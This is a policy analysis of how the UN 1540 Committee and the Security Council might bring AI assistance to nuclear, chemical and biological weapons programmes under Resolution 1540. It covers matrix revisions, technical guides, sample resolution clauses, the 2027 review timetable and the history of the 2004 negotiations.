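In August 2025 South Korea's delegate urged the Committee to follow developments in emerging science and technology. According to the United Nations, he also asked it to consider whether its matrix template, last revised in 2017, was still adequate. He didn't propose any wording or single out AI. His suggestion is still the best opening for a delegation that wants to change the template, because he made it as a Council member's delegate at a formal meeting and asked only for a review.

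The rows below illustrate what a revision could include. No government is known to have proposed them.

| Existing part of the matrix | Illustrative new row | What a state could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 2, beside the row on assistance | Assistance through software or online services, including AI models | A criminal law that covers knowing help by these means |
| Paragraph 3(d), beside "intangible technology transfers" | Electronic transfer of, and remote access to, controlled software and AI models | A licensing rule that applies to downloads and to use over the internet from abroad |
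| Paragraph 8(d), beside the row on informing industry | Information for AI developers and makers of biological design tools | A published notice, a meeting with companies or a named official they can contact |

There is no row for testing models before release because the 2004 text doesn't clearly require such tests, and a member that objected would have a good argument. The row on remote access is the most debatable of the three, since governments disagree over whether remote access is an export. It would need a note telling states that they may leave it blank.

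Even the modest additions under paragraphs 2 and 3(d) would put twelve more boxes in every state's matrix, most of them empty at first. A state's share of filled boxes would fall even if its laws hadn't changed, making comparisons with the 2016 and 2022 figures harder. A new template would also reach many states after they had sent their information for the 2027 review. UNODA reported in June 2026 that work on updating the matrices for that review had begun, and that states had been asked to send new information by the end of May.

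A government can avoid all this by using the existing rows. The United Nations guidelines call on states to report the steps they take under paragraphs 1 to 3 and, as appropriate, under paragraphs 6 to 10, which include work with industry. A state that amends its criminal code to cover assistance given through AI can report the change immediately, and the experts can cite it in the row on assistance. The Committee still has to approve the completed matrix, but a reference to a national statute would be hard to call a new policy. Twenty such entries would also give the Committee examples to work from if it later revised the template. The 1540 Committee's *Current Matrix Template* page has the blank form as an editable document, so a delegation can mark its proposed changes directly on the form.

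### A second technical guide

The 1540 Committee's first voluntary technical reference guide covers national export controls, the subject of paragraph 3(d) of Resolution 1540. The Committee's *What's New?* (2025), a log of additions to its website, lists the guide's adoption under 8 September 2025, a little over two years and nine months after the Council asked for such guides in Resolution 2663 of 30 November 2022.

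A second guide could follow the same path, and its chances would depend largely on its subject. "Artificial intelligence" would be a poor title because the resolution contains no duty on AI to explain, and members would first have to argue about whether there should be one. A guide to controlling software and intangible transfers would be based on paragraph 3(d) and could use AI design tools as one example among several. It would also help countries like Bhutan, whose rows on these subjects were blank in 2020 and which may never have had an AI developer to regulate.

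A delegation should first check whether the 2025 guide gives advice on software and electronic transfers. If it does, a short supplement on AI models would build on advice that all fifteen members have accepted, and might take much less time than a new guide. If it doesn't, that gap is a reason for a second guide.

If the Committee began a new guide in January 2027 and took as long as it did over the first, the guide would appear around October 2029. Advice tied to particular models or amounts of computing power would be out of date by then. The American control on model weights, which relied on a computing-power threshold, lasted four months. The guide would do better to explain legal techniques that stay useful for longer, such as how to word a catch-all clause so that it covers software, or how to decide whether remote use counts as an export.

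### The programme of work and the open briefing

The Committee is supposed to send the Council a programme of work each January. The current one runs from 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2027, according to Security Council Report. Laura Navalta, the British official who helped negotiate it, told UNODA that it prioritises technical assistance, involving all UN members, and scheduling events so that more of them can attend. Much of the year's work is putting the 2025 guide and a new outreach plan into use.

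None of that is about AI, but a workshop on software controls would count as technical assistance. Navalta also expects the programme to leave room for emerging issues, through extra agenda items or "informal-informals", which are unofficial meetings without the usual records. A member could ask for either now to discuss AI early. Any reference to AI in the programme itself has to wait for the 2027 version. A line about intangible technology transfers would probably have a better chance of being accepted than a heading on AI, which could easily be among the first things negotiators drop to secure agreement.

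States outside the Council can raise AI at the Committee's open briefing, where any UN member may speak. The Committee has moved the 2026 briefing from March to October, when disarmament experts are in New York for the General Assembly's First Committee. According to Security Council Report, 42 states and nine organisations made statements at the October 2025 briefing. The Committee later published the statements. Speeches aren't subject to the no-objection procedure, so a government can use its few minutes to describe its own law on AI assistance and ask others about theirs.

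### Outreach to states, companies and universities

Outreach is the Committee's closest existing tool to what it would need for AI, because the people who control the technology work for companies and universities. So far this outreach has mostly concerned trade. In November 2015 Germany hosted the fourth conference in the "Wiesbaden process", a series for industry. The conference covered how companies could help with strategic trade controls. UNODA and the German export-control office helped to organise it, and South Korea, the United States and the European Union contributed money, according to a UN Security Council (2016) document. The focus on trade continued in March 2026, when the Committee's experts and UNODA met the head of trade law at the delivery company DHL, who described how it screens shipments, customers and suppliers.

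A meeting with AI developers could copy that format. The experts would explain what paragraph 2 already requires of national criminal law, and the companies would explain what they can detect and how they respond when a user asks for help with a weapon. Officials who have worked only with freight companies would learn a lot from how AI companies differ. DHL checks customers against sanctions lists and looks at what is in the parcel, while a company that hosts a chatbot often knows little more about a user than an email address and a payment card but can see the whole conversation. Developers of open-weight models can see neither who is using a model nor what they ask it once people have downloaded the files, so the meeting should include them as well as companies that host their models.

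Universities matter because many biological design tools come from academic laboratories. The Permanent Mission of Germany sent the Committee a paper on engaging academia in export controls and asked for it to be posted among the experiences that states share under paragraph 8(d). Governments can use or ignore such papers. A country that has tried a measure with AI developers could submit a similar paper, and the other Committee members would be accepting only that the country had done what it described. This is probably the easiest way to get national practice on AI into the Committee's records.

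Some outreach doesn't depend on the Committee. UNODA relaunched its online course on Resolution 1540 in May 2026 with more material on science and technology, and participants at the launch asked about AI. Nearly 2,000 people have used the course since 2019. Also in May 2026, UNODA worked with the German export-control office on a conference for academics in Albania. UN offices and friendly governments can do a lot of teaching, although a UNODA course lacks the authority of a text approved by all fifteen Committee members.

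### Matching requests with offers

A state that needs help carrying out the resolution can send a request to the Committee, which publishes it and looks for a government or organisation able to respond. In 2025 the Committee published requests from Madagascar, Benin and Guatemala. It also issued a voluntary template for requests in January 2025, and in 2026 it agreed to discuss the findings of its assistance reports every six months.

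A government can already ask for help with AI. It might want a lawyer to check whether its ban on assistance covers software, or a scientist to train licensing officers unfamiliar with protein-design programs. The United Kingdom offers legal and regulatory expertise, as MacNaughtan told the Council in March 2026, and governments that have set up AI institutes could also register offers. But finding someone to help would be difficult, because there are few specialists and most already have more testing to do at home than they can manage.

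Funding is a further obstacle. In November 2025, for example, UNODA presented a proposed AI tool for identifying controlled goods to possible donors in Vancouver, and in June 2026 it was still inviting governments and organisations to contribute. That is a fairly short time for a UN project, so it doesn't show that donors have rejected the tool. But it suggests that a state asking for help with AI should expect to wait.

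A country without a licensing authority has to create one before it can license exports of AI models. Assistance on AI will be most useful where the basic laws exist and a few added words would extend them to software. In other countries, it could draw scarce officials away from securing pathogens and chemicals, materials a weapon-maker needs no matter how good the AI advice is.

### Fifteen possible objections and five vetoes

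The no-objection procedure suits routine business, because a government indifferent to a proposal can let it through without doing anything. It works badly for anything contested, because one government can block a proposal that the other fourteen support.

A step that needs no resolution can be easier to block, because any one of the Committee's fifteen members can stop a proposal, while in the Council only the five permanent members have that power. Suppose each member has a 5% chance of objecting, independently of the others. A Committee proposal would then have a 46% chance of passing without an objection, while a resolution with enough votes would have a 77% chance of avoiding a veto. These figures are only an illustration, since governments don't act independently and they bargain before they object.

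The ten extra members who can block action in the Committee may matter less than their number suggests. Russia, the country that the United States accuses of obstructing the Committee, could veto a resolution anyway. But a veto is public, and since 2022 the General Assembly has met to debate each one, usually within ten working days. An objection in the Committee attracts much less attention. British statements have referred to "some Committee members", and only the American statement named a country. A government that would hesitate to veto a resolution on terrorists and nerve agents can therefore hold up a workshop on the same subject with almost no political consequences.

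In November 2022 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2663, which renewed the Committee's mandate for ten years. Three years later the Committee, which has the same permanent members as the Council, could not agree on a one-year plan.

### The record since January 2025

The Committee began 2025 without a chair. Council members hadn't agreed on who would lead the Council's subsidiary bodies, so each month's Council president filled in. The Committee's log lists Panama's ambassador, Eloy Alfaro de Alba, as chair only from 2 June, and the summary of the year's first formal meeting followed a month later. In August he reported that the Committee was still working on its programme, and it never agreed on one for that year.

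The delay in 2026 was shorter. The Committee accepted a programme in February, but in mid-March it again had no chair, and the United States briefed the Council in the chair's place. MacNaughtan welcomed the agreement on the programme and added that, after recent years, it "cannot be taken for granted".

Disputes over the experts have been more damaging for AI. The Committee must approve their attendance at outside events, and members have blocked it by objecting. According to the United Nations, the American delegate said at the August 2025 meeting that Russia had hindered the experts' participation, particularly in events that Western countries sponsored or that dealt with sensitive topics such as the development of synthetic pathogens. The delegate also said that Russia had objected to an expert joining a forum on national implementation of the Biological Weapons Convention. In March 2026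 the United Kingdom was still complaining that objections kept experts from thematic and regional events.

Russia replies that the experts must act under the Committee's strict direction, and it opposes what it describes as attempts to take them beyond their mandate. The rule supports Russia insofar as the experts work for the Committee, whose members are entitled to decide where they go. The United States wants the Committee to supervise them less closely, but changing the arrangement would require agreement.

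The details of the American account come from only one party to the dispute. Britain's complaints support the claim that members have blocked experts from attending meetings, but not the claim about which topics led them to do so. If the second claim is right, experts who are not allowed to attend a meeting on synthetic pathogens are unlikely to get permission for one on the AI models that could help design them. That would hamper work on AI, because governments worry more about AI assistance with synthetic pathogens than with anything else.

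In the year without a programme, the Committee still adopted its first technical guide, a multi-year outreach plan and a paper on how to conduct the 2027 review. It also took part in 26 outreach events and held its first training course for Latin American and Caribbean contacts since 2016. Members seem able to agree on export controls, training and procedure even in a difficult year, so proposals on AI have a better chance if they are presented as part of one of those subjects.

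### Advice without duties

The Committee couldn't oblige a government to regulate AI, even if all its members agreed. The WTO notes that the resolution doesn't prescribe specific trade measures, although several countries have introduced export controls to comply with it. The Committee can't prescribe such measures by adding a row to its matrix. It states in the matrix's preface that information on voluntary commitments is for reporting only and creates no legal obligation.

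A government that doesn't want to control AI models can leave the new boxes empty, ignore the guide and decline the training. The tools will mainly help governments that are willing but lack a model law to work from or a trained official, and there are probably many. The tools will have little effect on a country that hosts a major developer and prefers not to regulate it.

Matrix entries on AI could still affect the law over time, as evidence of state practice. Members that dislike the broad reading of the resolution know this, so they have reason to object even to a matrix row that looks harmless.

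### Signs that this route is failing

A delegation that begins with the Committee should decide beforehand what would make it stop waiting. The dates here are rough, but each of these signs would be visible from outside or to any Council member:

- The Committee has no programme of work by April 2027, or agrees on one only after removing every reference to emerging technology and intangible transfers.
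- It finishes the 2027 review without having discussed whether the 2017 template is adequate.
- Members let the experts attend ordinary customs and trade events but refuse invitations to meetings on AI or synthetic biology. One refusal could be about the host or the budget, while three or four in a year would be a pattern.
- Governments report laws on AI assistance, and the Committee leaves them out of the approved matrices.
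- A request for help with software controls goes through two of the six-monthly discussions without an offer.
- By the end of 2027 the Committee has begun neither a second guide nor a supplement to the first.

Answering the outstanding request would take money and specialists, which a new resolution wouldn't automatically supply. Repeated refusals to let experts discuss AI would be more serious because they would keep the Committee from learning about the subject, and better drafting or more patience wouldn't change that.

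## Adding AI duties through a follow-up resolution

The Security Council can add duties on AI in a follow-up resolution without amending Resolution 1540. It has adopted five follow-ups since 2006, but none gave states a new binding duty. A binding duty on AI would therefore go further than any of them, while asking the 1540 Committee to study AI would be fairly ordinary. The 2027 comprehensive review is the obvious time to propose either, although two of its planning deadlines have already passed.

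### How a follow-up works

When the Council returns to a subject, it usually adopts a new resolution that recalls and reaffirms the earlier one and adds further paragraphs. Both resolutions then apply. If they conflict, the later one would normally prevail because the same body adopted both, so a cautious drafter states in the new resolution that the duties in Resolution 1540 remain unchanged.

The definitions in the footnote to Resolution 1540 apply only to that resolution. A follow-up that uses the same terms should say that the 2004 definitions apply to it too, or governments could dispute whether the terms mean the same thing in both.

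The Council could base a new Chapter VII duty on its 2004 finding, because a follow-up resolution would treat AI assistance as one more way of obtaining the weapons. The Council would not have to find that AI itself is a threat, a finding that many governments that want the technology would resist.

### The five follow-ups

| Resolution | Year | What the Council added |
|---|---|---|
| 1673 | 2006 | Two more years for the Committee, with a request to intensify its efforts |
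| 1810 | 2008 | Three more years; encouragement for states to draw up voluntary action plans; a request that the Committee consider a comprehensive review |
| 1977 | 2011 | Ten more years; a formal Group of Experts; two further comprehensive reviews |
| 2325 | 2016 | Endorsement of that year's review; more attention to enforcement, finance, the security of materials and export controls; paragraphs on science and technology |
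| 2663 | 2022 | Ten more years, to November 2032; two further reviews; voluntary technical guides; the technology paragraphs again |

The table leaves out three short resolutions. One added a ninth expert in 2012, and the other two extended the Committee's mandate in 2021 and 2022 while it finished an overdue review.

In all five follow-ups, the Council used "decides" for the Committee's own affairs, such as its lifespan and reviews. It used softer language for states, reminding them of their 2004 duties and asking them to do more. Members sometimes struggled to agree even on that. Resolution 2663 passed unanimously, but the American representative regretted that one member had blocked stronger elements, according to *Resolution 1540 renewal ‘shows Security Council flexibility’* in the export control journal WorldECR.

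In the preamble to its 2011 follow-up resolution, the Council recognised that states need to control "intangible transfers of technology" and access to information that could be used for the weapons covered by Resolution 1540. This comes close to describing AI assistance, since a chatbot's answer is information and downloading a model is an intangible transfer. The preamble imposes no obligations, but lawyers can use it to interpret the operative paragraphs, and delegations can reuse its wording, which the Council has already accepted.

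### The paragraphs on science and technology

Paragraphs 7 and 8 of Resolution 2325 are the closest the follow-up resolutions come to operative text on AI. There, the Council called on states to take account of "rapid advances in science and technology" when implementing Resolution 1540, and requested the Committee to "take note in its work, where relevant" of how proliferation risks are changing, including through non-State actors' use of such advances. Paragraphs 14 and 15 of Resolution 2663 repeat this with little change.

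None of these paragraphs binds states. A government that discussed AI at one meeting between ministries could say it had taken technological advances into account. The Committee has less freedom, because a request from the Council to a body it created is in effect an instruction. Still, "take note" requires very little, and "where relevant" lets a reluctant member argue that a particular technology isn't relevant.

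The paragraphs don't name AI, but they plainly cover it. In March 2023, less than four months after the Council adopted Resolution 2663, the United Arab Emirates' delegate warned that non-State actors might misuse AI to acquire or develop these weapons. He wanted governments and technology companies to develop safeguards and monitoring together, according to the United Nations' *Resolution 1540 (2004) Vital Component in Non-Proliferation Architecture*. France's delegate said at the same meeting that the Committee must remain able to cope with new developments. A member that wants the 2027 review to discuss AI can therefore say that the Council has already asked the Committee to follow the subject.

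### The force of each verb

"Decides", followed by "shall", creates a duty, even if the Council attaches no penalty for ignoring it.

"Calls upon" normally introduces a strong request, which governments can refuse, though they may have to explain why. Such a paragraph can sometimes be binding, however. In the Namibia case, the ICJ held that states were bound by a paragraph beginning with "calls upon" because it spelled out the consequences of the Council's finding that South Africa's presence in Namibia was illegal. A paragraph calling on states to punish people who knowingly use AI to help a weapon-maker might be binding for the same reason, since paragraph 2 of Resolution 1540 already requires that. States would not be bound by a call to test AI models before release, because no earlier duty requires such testing.

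"Encourages" is weaker still, and a state hardly has to justify doing nothing in response. Delegations that fear a request will later become a duty often ask for this verb.

The Committee's figures give a rough idea of the difference between calling upon states and encouraging them. In 2004 the Council called upon states to submit a first report, and 185 of 193 have done so, many of them years late. The Council has only encouraged voluntary action plans, and there were 38 by March 2023, according to the Committee's chair. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a first report mostly describes existing laws while an action plan commits officials to new work, and only the reports had a deadline. Still, if a follow-up resolution only encouraged governments to regulate AI models, the response would probably be closer to the 38 action plans than to the 185 reports.

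### A clarification of "technology"

The Council could add AI by clarifying an existing term, creating a duty or giving the Committee a task. The three sample clauses that follow are the author's own illustrations, and no government is known to have proposed them. A clarification might read:

> *Affirms* that "technology", in the definition of related materials in resolution 1540 (2004), includes AI models adapted to design toxic chemicals or biological agents;

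With this clause, a government could no longer argue that a design model falls outside Resolution 1540 because it is software or a file of numbers. The clause deliberately leaves out general chatbots because a text that described all of them as weapons-related technology would have little chance of adoption.

Adding AI to Resolution 1540 through a follow-up resolution would change less than it seems to, because a treaty, arrangement or control list would still have to cover the item. A state with no such entry would still have nothing to control. The drafters could remove that condition for certain models, but that would create a new duty, and they should expect other delegations to treat it as one.

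A clarification would also imply that some governments had been in breach for years, because it explains what a text has meant all along. Adding the words "for the purposes of future implementation" would mostly solve this problem.

### A new duty

A duty would have to reach the case that the 2004 text handles worst, a company whose product helps someone without the company's knowledge:

> *Decides* that all States shall require providers of advanced AI models to take effective measures to prevent non-State actors from using them to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;

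Every noun in this clause would take time to negotiate. If "providers" covers only companies that host a model, the clause would not apply to those that publish open-weight models. If it covers publishers too, "effective measures" becomes very demanding, because publishers lose control of a model once they release it. The most workable solution may be to expressly require tests before publication.

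"Advanced" is harder to define. A threshold based on computing power would have the same weaknesses as the American control of January 2025. A threshold based on what a model can do is closer to the concern, but most governments have nobody who can test for it. The Council could leave the definition to each state, as it did with "appropriate" in 2004, but countries would again reach different answers.

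The duty would apply to all 193 UN member states, though only a few have developers of advanced models. Most of the others would have to pass a law that applied to almost nobody at first. The law could still be useful, because developers and servers can move to the country with the weakest rules. But passing it would take time from officials who are still working to meet the requirements Resolution 1540 set in 2004. Starting the duty two years after adoption would help them. A clause requiring the Council to review the duty after three years would also make sense, because the evidence on how much AI helps people make weapons of mass destruction is uncertain.

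Some governments would also want protection for ordinary uses of AI. At the March 2023 meeting, Brazil's delegate said that controls under Resolution 1540 shouldn't hinder access to technology for peaceful purposes. China's delegate agreed and spoke of a right to "enjoy the dividends of technological advancement". The sponsors would give up little by adding a sentence that preserves peaceful research and trade, provided that it didn't exempt every model with a peaceful use, since nearly all models have one.

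### A new task for the Committee

The third device is aimed at the Committee and leaves states' legal duties alone:

> *Requests* the 1540 Committee to examine how States address AI assistance to non-State actors seeking such weapons, and to report its findings within 18 months;

This resembles what the Council has done in every follow-up resolution. It would also improve on the present technology paragraphs, in which the Council only asks the Committee to take note, by naming AI and setting a date.

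However, the Committee would still have to agree on its findings under the no-objection procedure, which could take as long as the first technical guide did. A drafter can reduce this risk by asking the Group of Experts to send its own analysis to the Committee by a fixed date, so that a document exists even if members can't agree on what to conclude from it. Some members would probably resist giving the experts that much independence.

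One resolution can contain all three devices. A delegation that wants them all should put each in its own paragraph, so that it can drop the duty in negotiations and keep the task.

### How the Counter-Terrorism Committee took on new subjects

The Counter-Terrorism Committee is a precedent for this approach. The Council created it in September 2001 through Resolution 1373, which also obliges states to suppress the financing of terrorism and deny terrorists safe haven. All fifteen Council members sit on the committee. The Council later gave it two subjects that the resolution had barely addressed.

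In Resolution 1624 of September 2005, the Security Council called upon states to prohibit incitement to terrorism by law, without invoking Chapter VII. It also directed the Counter-Terrorism Committee to raise the subject with governments and report back within a year. Incitement laws restrict speech, and countries disagree about how far they may go, which helps explain why the Council "called upon" states to act rather than requiring them to. Rules on publishing AI models could meet a similar objection, since researchers regard publication as part of scientific freedom.

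The Council went much further in Resolution 2178 of September 2014, after thousands of people had travelled to join armed groups in Syria and Iraq. Acting under Chapter VII, it required states to make it a serious crime to travel abroad for terrorism, or to finance or organise such travel. It asked the Counter-Terrorism Committee, "within its existing mandate", to identify gaps in states' ability to stop these travellers.

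Both resolutions gave the committee and its staff more work. They had to raise incitement with governments, and they published global surveys of measures against it in 2012 and 2016. In 2015 they produced three reports on foreign fighters, and a special meeting in Madrid led to 35 guiding principles. The committee added more principles in 2018.

Staff numbers changed much less. The Council had already decided in 2004 to give the committee a permanent office, the Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate. Descriptions from before and after 2014 usually give its size as about forty people. Neither resolution created posts, so existing staff seem to have taken on most of the extra work.

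The precedent shows that the Council can legally add a subject to an existing committee years later, by request or by binding decision, without reopening the founding text. It is less encouraging about capacity, because forty people can absorb a new subject more easily than the 1540 Committee's Group of Experts, which had six of its nine posts filled in March 2026, according to Security Council Report's *What's In Blue* (2026). If a follow-up resolution added AI without adding an expert, a specialist in export licences or nuclear materials would have to learn about AI alongside their other work.

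Counter-terrorism officials are now dealing with AI too. In September 2026 the Council met to mark 25 years since the 2001 attacks, and militants' use of AI was among the expected topics. Members were preparing to adopt a presidential statement, which imposes no duties. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) described the talks over its references to specific groups and new language on technology as reportedly tense. If a non-binding statement was this hard to negotiate, a binding paragraph, which would begin with "decides", will be harder.

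### What the 2027 review can do

The review offers a way to propose all this without appearing to single out AI. In December 2025 the Committee adopted a modalities paper setting out how it will conduct the review, under which the report may recommend adjustments to the Committee's mandate. In March 2026 MacNaughtan told the Council that the review was a chance to develop "clear recommendations to strengthen the resolution", and that the spread of new technologies had made the threat more acute.

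A recommendation doesn't change anyone's duties, so the Council would still have to adopt a resolution. But the Council has usually followed its Committee's reviews. The Committee's chair noted in an October 2025 statement that successor resolutions have endorsed earlier reviews (1540 Committee, 2025).

The Council has acted quickly on the 1540 Committee's reviews. Security Council Report's *August 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) shows that the last review came out on 29 November 2022 and that members adopted Resolution 2663 the next day. They must have negotiated the resolution while the Committee was finishing the report, so a delegation that waits for the final report before drafting a paragraph on AI will be too late.

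The year 2016 is a better comparison for 2027 than 2022 is. In 2022 the Committee's mandate was about to expire, so members had to vote on a resolution. In 2016 the mandate had more than four years left, much as it will in 2027. The Council could have let the review pass without a resolution, but it adopted Resolution 2325. Spain chaired the Committee, and the 1540 Committee's *Summary record of the 69th meeting* (2016) shows the Spanish ambassador opening a meeting on the review on 20 June. Spain was also president of the Council in December, when members voted. Having a determined chair that also controlled the agenda at the right time probably helped a great deal, but the Committee has had no chair in 2026.

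### What had happened by December 2026

The modalities paper called for work plans on the review's themes by 30 June 2026 and more detailed plans by 31 July. Neither the plans nor any announcement of their approval appears to be public, so it is unclear whether the plans cover AI.

On 29 June, one day before the first planning deadline, the experts briefed Adedeji Ebo, a UNODA director, on the review, according to UNODA. Apart from the work on the matrices, this is the clearest sign of preparation. It shows that the experts were at least working on the review when the plans were due, but not that the Committee's members had agreed to anything.

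The more visible problem is that the Committee has no chair. Council members allocate all their committee chairs as a package, and in 2026 they couldn't agree on it, mainly because of a dispute unrelated to Resolution 1540. China and Russia reject Western governments' view that UN sanctions on Iran are back in force, so they refuse to accept a chair for the 1737 Committee, which oversees those sanctions. Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) called this the longest period without chairs since the Council began recording these allocations in 1979.

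The dispute continued in late November, when VOA's *유엔 안보리, 대북제재 이행 비공개 논의…감시 체계 공백 장기화* reported that Latvia was standing in as chair of the North Korea sanctions committee for the same reason. allAfrica's *How Liberia Plans to Steer the Choice of the Next UN Secretary-General* reported that on 1 December members failed to agree on the Council's programme for the month because of a proposed briefing on the 1737 Committee.

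In the meantime, the monthly presidents have again filled in, doing only the most urgent work, which Security Council Report describes as a "bare-minimum" approach. Some members apparently think that running the committees as usual would reduce the pressure to settle the dispute. The elected and incoming members complained in the Latvian Foreign Ministry's *Joint press stakeout on subsidiary bodies* that the delay had already disrupted the committees' work and held up decisions. The review needs someone to follow up on overdue plans and broker wording for months, which a president who serves for only one month can hardly do.

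### The Council of 2027

*Впервые в истории* (2026), a Latvian news report from bb.lv, lists the ten elected members for 2027. Five of them, Austria, Kyrgyzstan, Portugal, Trinidad and Tobago, and Zimbabwe, join in January. The other five, Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Latvia, and Liberia, leave at the end of the year, so a resolution that slips into 2028 would need new supporters.

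A state that wants AI in the report would most naturally approach Latvia first. Latvia made AI and emerging technologies the focus of its Council presidency in November 2026. It also set up an informal expert group on emerging threats with Greece, which leaves the Council in December. Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency* reports that Latvia's ambassador said the Council doesn't intend to set global rules for AI, which she described as the General Assembly's task. A proposal limited to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons could fit within that view, but a general duty to regulate advanced models would be harder to defend.

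In August 2025, South Korea suggested reconsidering the matrix template. It left the Council at the end of that year, so another member would have to take up the idea.

The order of presidencies could matter almost as much as the membership. The presidency rotates in English alphabetical order, with Portugal in January, Russia in February, Austria in July, Bahrain in August, China in September, Colombia in October and the Democratic Republic of the Congo in November. The Council's written rule, quoted in *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, requires the president to act as chair only in January, but members have continued the practice for the rest of the year. If the deadlock continued, Austria would be responsible for the open meeting in July, and China would take over on the day the draft report is due.

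A caretaker can choose not to act, though it can't rewrite the report alone. In May 2026 China preferred not to circulate a report of the 1737 Committee during its presidency, and Colombia circulated it after taking over in June. A one-month delay would be much more serious in September 2027, because the final report is due at the end of November.

### Working back from November 2027

The modalities paper sets the dates for the open meeting, the draft and the final report. The earlier dates in the table below are estimates of when a proposal would have to be ready.

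| Date | Stage of the review | What a state wanting AI in the report would do |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 to January 2027 | Members negotiate the Committee's next programme of work | Find a Council member to sponsor the subject, and ask for an agenda item on technology |
| By the end of March 2027 | Experts continue to update the matrices | Send the Committee any national law or policy on AI assistance |
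| By the end of April 2027 | Experts need material for the draft | Circulate a short paper with the exact finding and recommendation it wants |
| July 2027 | Open meeting | Present the paper with supporters from several regions |
| 1 September 2027 | Draft report | Check the draft, and have wording for a resolution ready |
| September and October 2027 | Negotiation and translation | Defend the paragraph, and negotiate the resolution alongside it |
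| 30 November 2027 | Final report | Press for a vote before the elected membership changes |

The end of April is the most important of the estimated dates because a proposal made by then would give the experts four months to use it before the draft is due, and other governments time to consult their capitals before July. A state that first raised AI at the open meeting would leave the experts only a few weeks. A state that waited until after 1 September would be asking fifteen members to accept a new subject in a text they were already trying to finish. Translation will leave even less time in the autumn, since the British official Laura Navalta told UNODA that it takes longer after UN staff cuts.

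Although the opportunity in mid-2026 was missed, a member can still ask the Committee to cover AI under whatever theme deals with technology or export controls, and the technology paragraphs of Resolution 2663 support the request. The deadline for states' updated information passed in May 2026, but the experts are short of evidence on AI and are unlikely to refuse a relevant law because a state submitted it late.

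The review may finish late. The previous one was due before the Committee's mandate expired in April 2021 but appeared 19 months later, after a pandemic and two extensions. Because the present mandate lasts until 2032, a late report wouldn't threaten the Committee's existence, but members would also have no approaching expiry date as a reason to finish. The Council doesn't legally need the report before it votes. If the review stalls, a member can put a short resolution on AI directly to the Council without getting all fifteen members of the Committee to agree.

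## Judging the risk of reopening the 2004 text

A resolution that adds a duty on AI would need votes from governments that have old complaints about Resolution 1540. Members might demand changes to points settled in 2004 in return for their support, or put on record that Resolution 1540 doesn't cover AI. The negotiations of 2016 and 2022 give little reason to expect that existing duties would be lost. The more realistic danger is that members put a narrow reading on record, which careless sponsors could bring about themselves.

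### What "reopening" could mean

Reopening the text could mean that the Council repeals or weakens a duty it imposed in 2004. That would take a new decision with nine votes and no veto, and no permanent member has shown any wish for it. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States all sponsored the original text, and China's foreign ministry still said in November 2024 that the resolution plays a significant role in preventing proliferation. But the veto doesn't protect against a bad bargain, because sponsors of a new text who badly want a paragraph on AI might themselves accept a weaker rule on exports to get it.

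It could also mean deadlock. The sponsors lose the vote or withdraw their draft, and every duty from 2004 remains as it was.

The Council could instead state explicitly that AI lies outside Resolution 1540. In an adopted resolution, that statement would be authoritative and would remove states' existing duty to outlaw knowing assistance through an AI model. The same statement in one ambassador's speech would carry much less weight, but it could still be cited years later, as lawyers still cite what Pakistan's ambassador said in April 2004 about which paragraphs bind states.

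Sponsors can make this last outcome more likely without meaning to. If they argue that a new resolution is needed because Resolution 1540 has a gap on AI, and the draft then fails, opponents can cite that argument to support a narrow reading of the existing text.

### The bargains of 2003 and 2004

President George W. Bush asked for Resolution 1540 in a speech to the General Assembly in September 2003. According to the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, his officials took nearly three months to draft it, another three to persuade the other four permanent members, and a final month to win over the ten elected ones. The association quoted a US official as saying in March 2004, "At one point or another, everybody had objected to something."

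The elected members resented that the permanent five had consulted among themselves first. Even when explaining his vote in favour, Pakistan's ambassador complained of long, restricted consultations among the five. In the final weeks, the sponsors revised the draft three times and met the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. They also agreed to an open debate on 22 April, where 48 states spoke, according to Reaching Critical Will.

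Interdiction, which means stopping a ship or vehicle suspected of carrying illicit cargo, was one of the hardest points to negotiate. Early drafts called on states to prevent dangerous shipments "and if necessary interdict" them, according to an article in the journal of the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation. China doubted that intercepting ships was lawful, and its ambassador told the open debate that the reference had been removed at his delegation's request, according to the UN Security Council's record of the meeting. When a reporter asked the American ambassador, John Negroponte, whether the United States had dropped the word in exchange for China's acceptance, he asked for other questions, according to a transcript published by the Acronym Institute.

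Although China had the reference to interdiction removed, the United States still claimed that the resolution supported the practice. After the vote, the American representative urged all countries, "as called for in the resolution", to "stop, impede, intercept" illicit trafficking, and praised the Proliferation Security Initiative. Much of the 2004 text is similarly open to conflicting readings, which is why governments are nervous about anyone asking what it means. An AI draft doesn't need to address interdiction, because a download can't be stopped by boarding a ship.

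Disarmament was a matter of principle for many states without nuclear weapons. Algeria's ambassador called proliferation and disarmament parts of the same equation and reminded the five nuclear powers that they had promised in 2000 to eliminate their arsenals. Spain, a sponsor, replied that too many paragraphs on disarmament would dilute the text. The sponsors settled on a non-binding reference in the preamble, but in the Council's 2007 debate, Cuba, Indonesia, Iran and South Africa argued that efforts like Resolution 1540 were pushing disarmament aside.

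States also wanted assurance that the resolution would not change their treaty rights and duties. According to Spain's ambassador, this safeguard was in paragraph 11 of the draft debated on 22 April; it became paragraph 5 of the final text. Pakistan, which has not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, also obtained wording that limits references to treaties to the states that are parties to them. After the vote, the American representative said that the resolution would not alter the Non-Proliferation Treaty regime, and the Russian representative said that it did not impede scientific and technical cooperation for peaceful purposes.

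The Committee's voting rule was also part of the 2004 bargain. France's ambassador promised that the Committee would take all its decisions unanimously and called this the best guarantee that it would act dispassionately. A proposal to loosen the no-objection procedure, even a sensible one, would therefore reopen that bargain more directly than a paragraph on AI would.

### Objections to the Council as a legislator

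The most fundamental objection was to the Council making general law. The day before the vote, Nambiar (2004) complained in *Letter dated 27 April 2004 from the Permanent Representative of India* of the Council's increasing tendency to assume "legislative and treaty-making powers". He wrote that India generally supported the resolution's aim but would not accept obligations from treaties it had not joined. Nor would it accept outside standards on matters for its own parliament if they conflicted with its constitution or interests. Iran's representative, Danesh-Yazdi, said in *Statement by Mr. Danesh-Yazdi on the Draft Resolution on Nonproliferation* that the Charter gave the Council no authority to act as a "global legislature".

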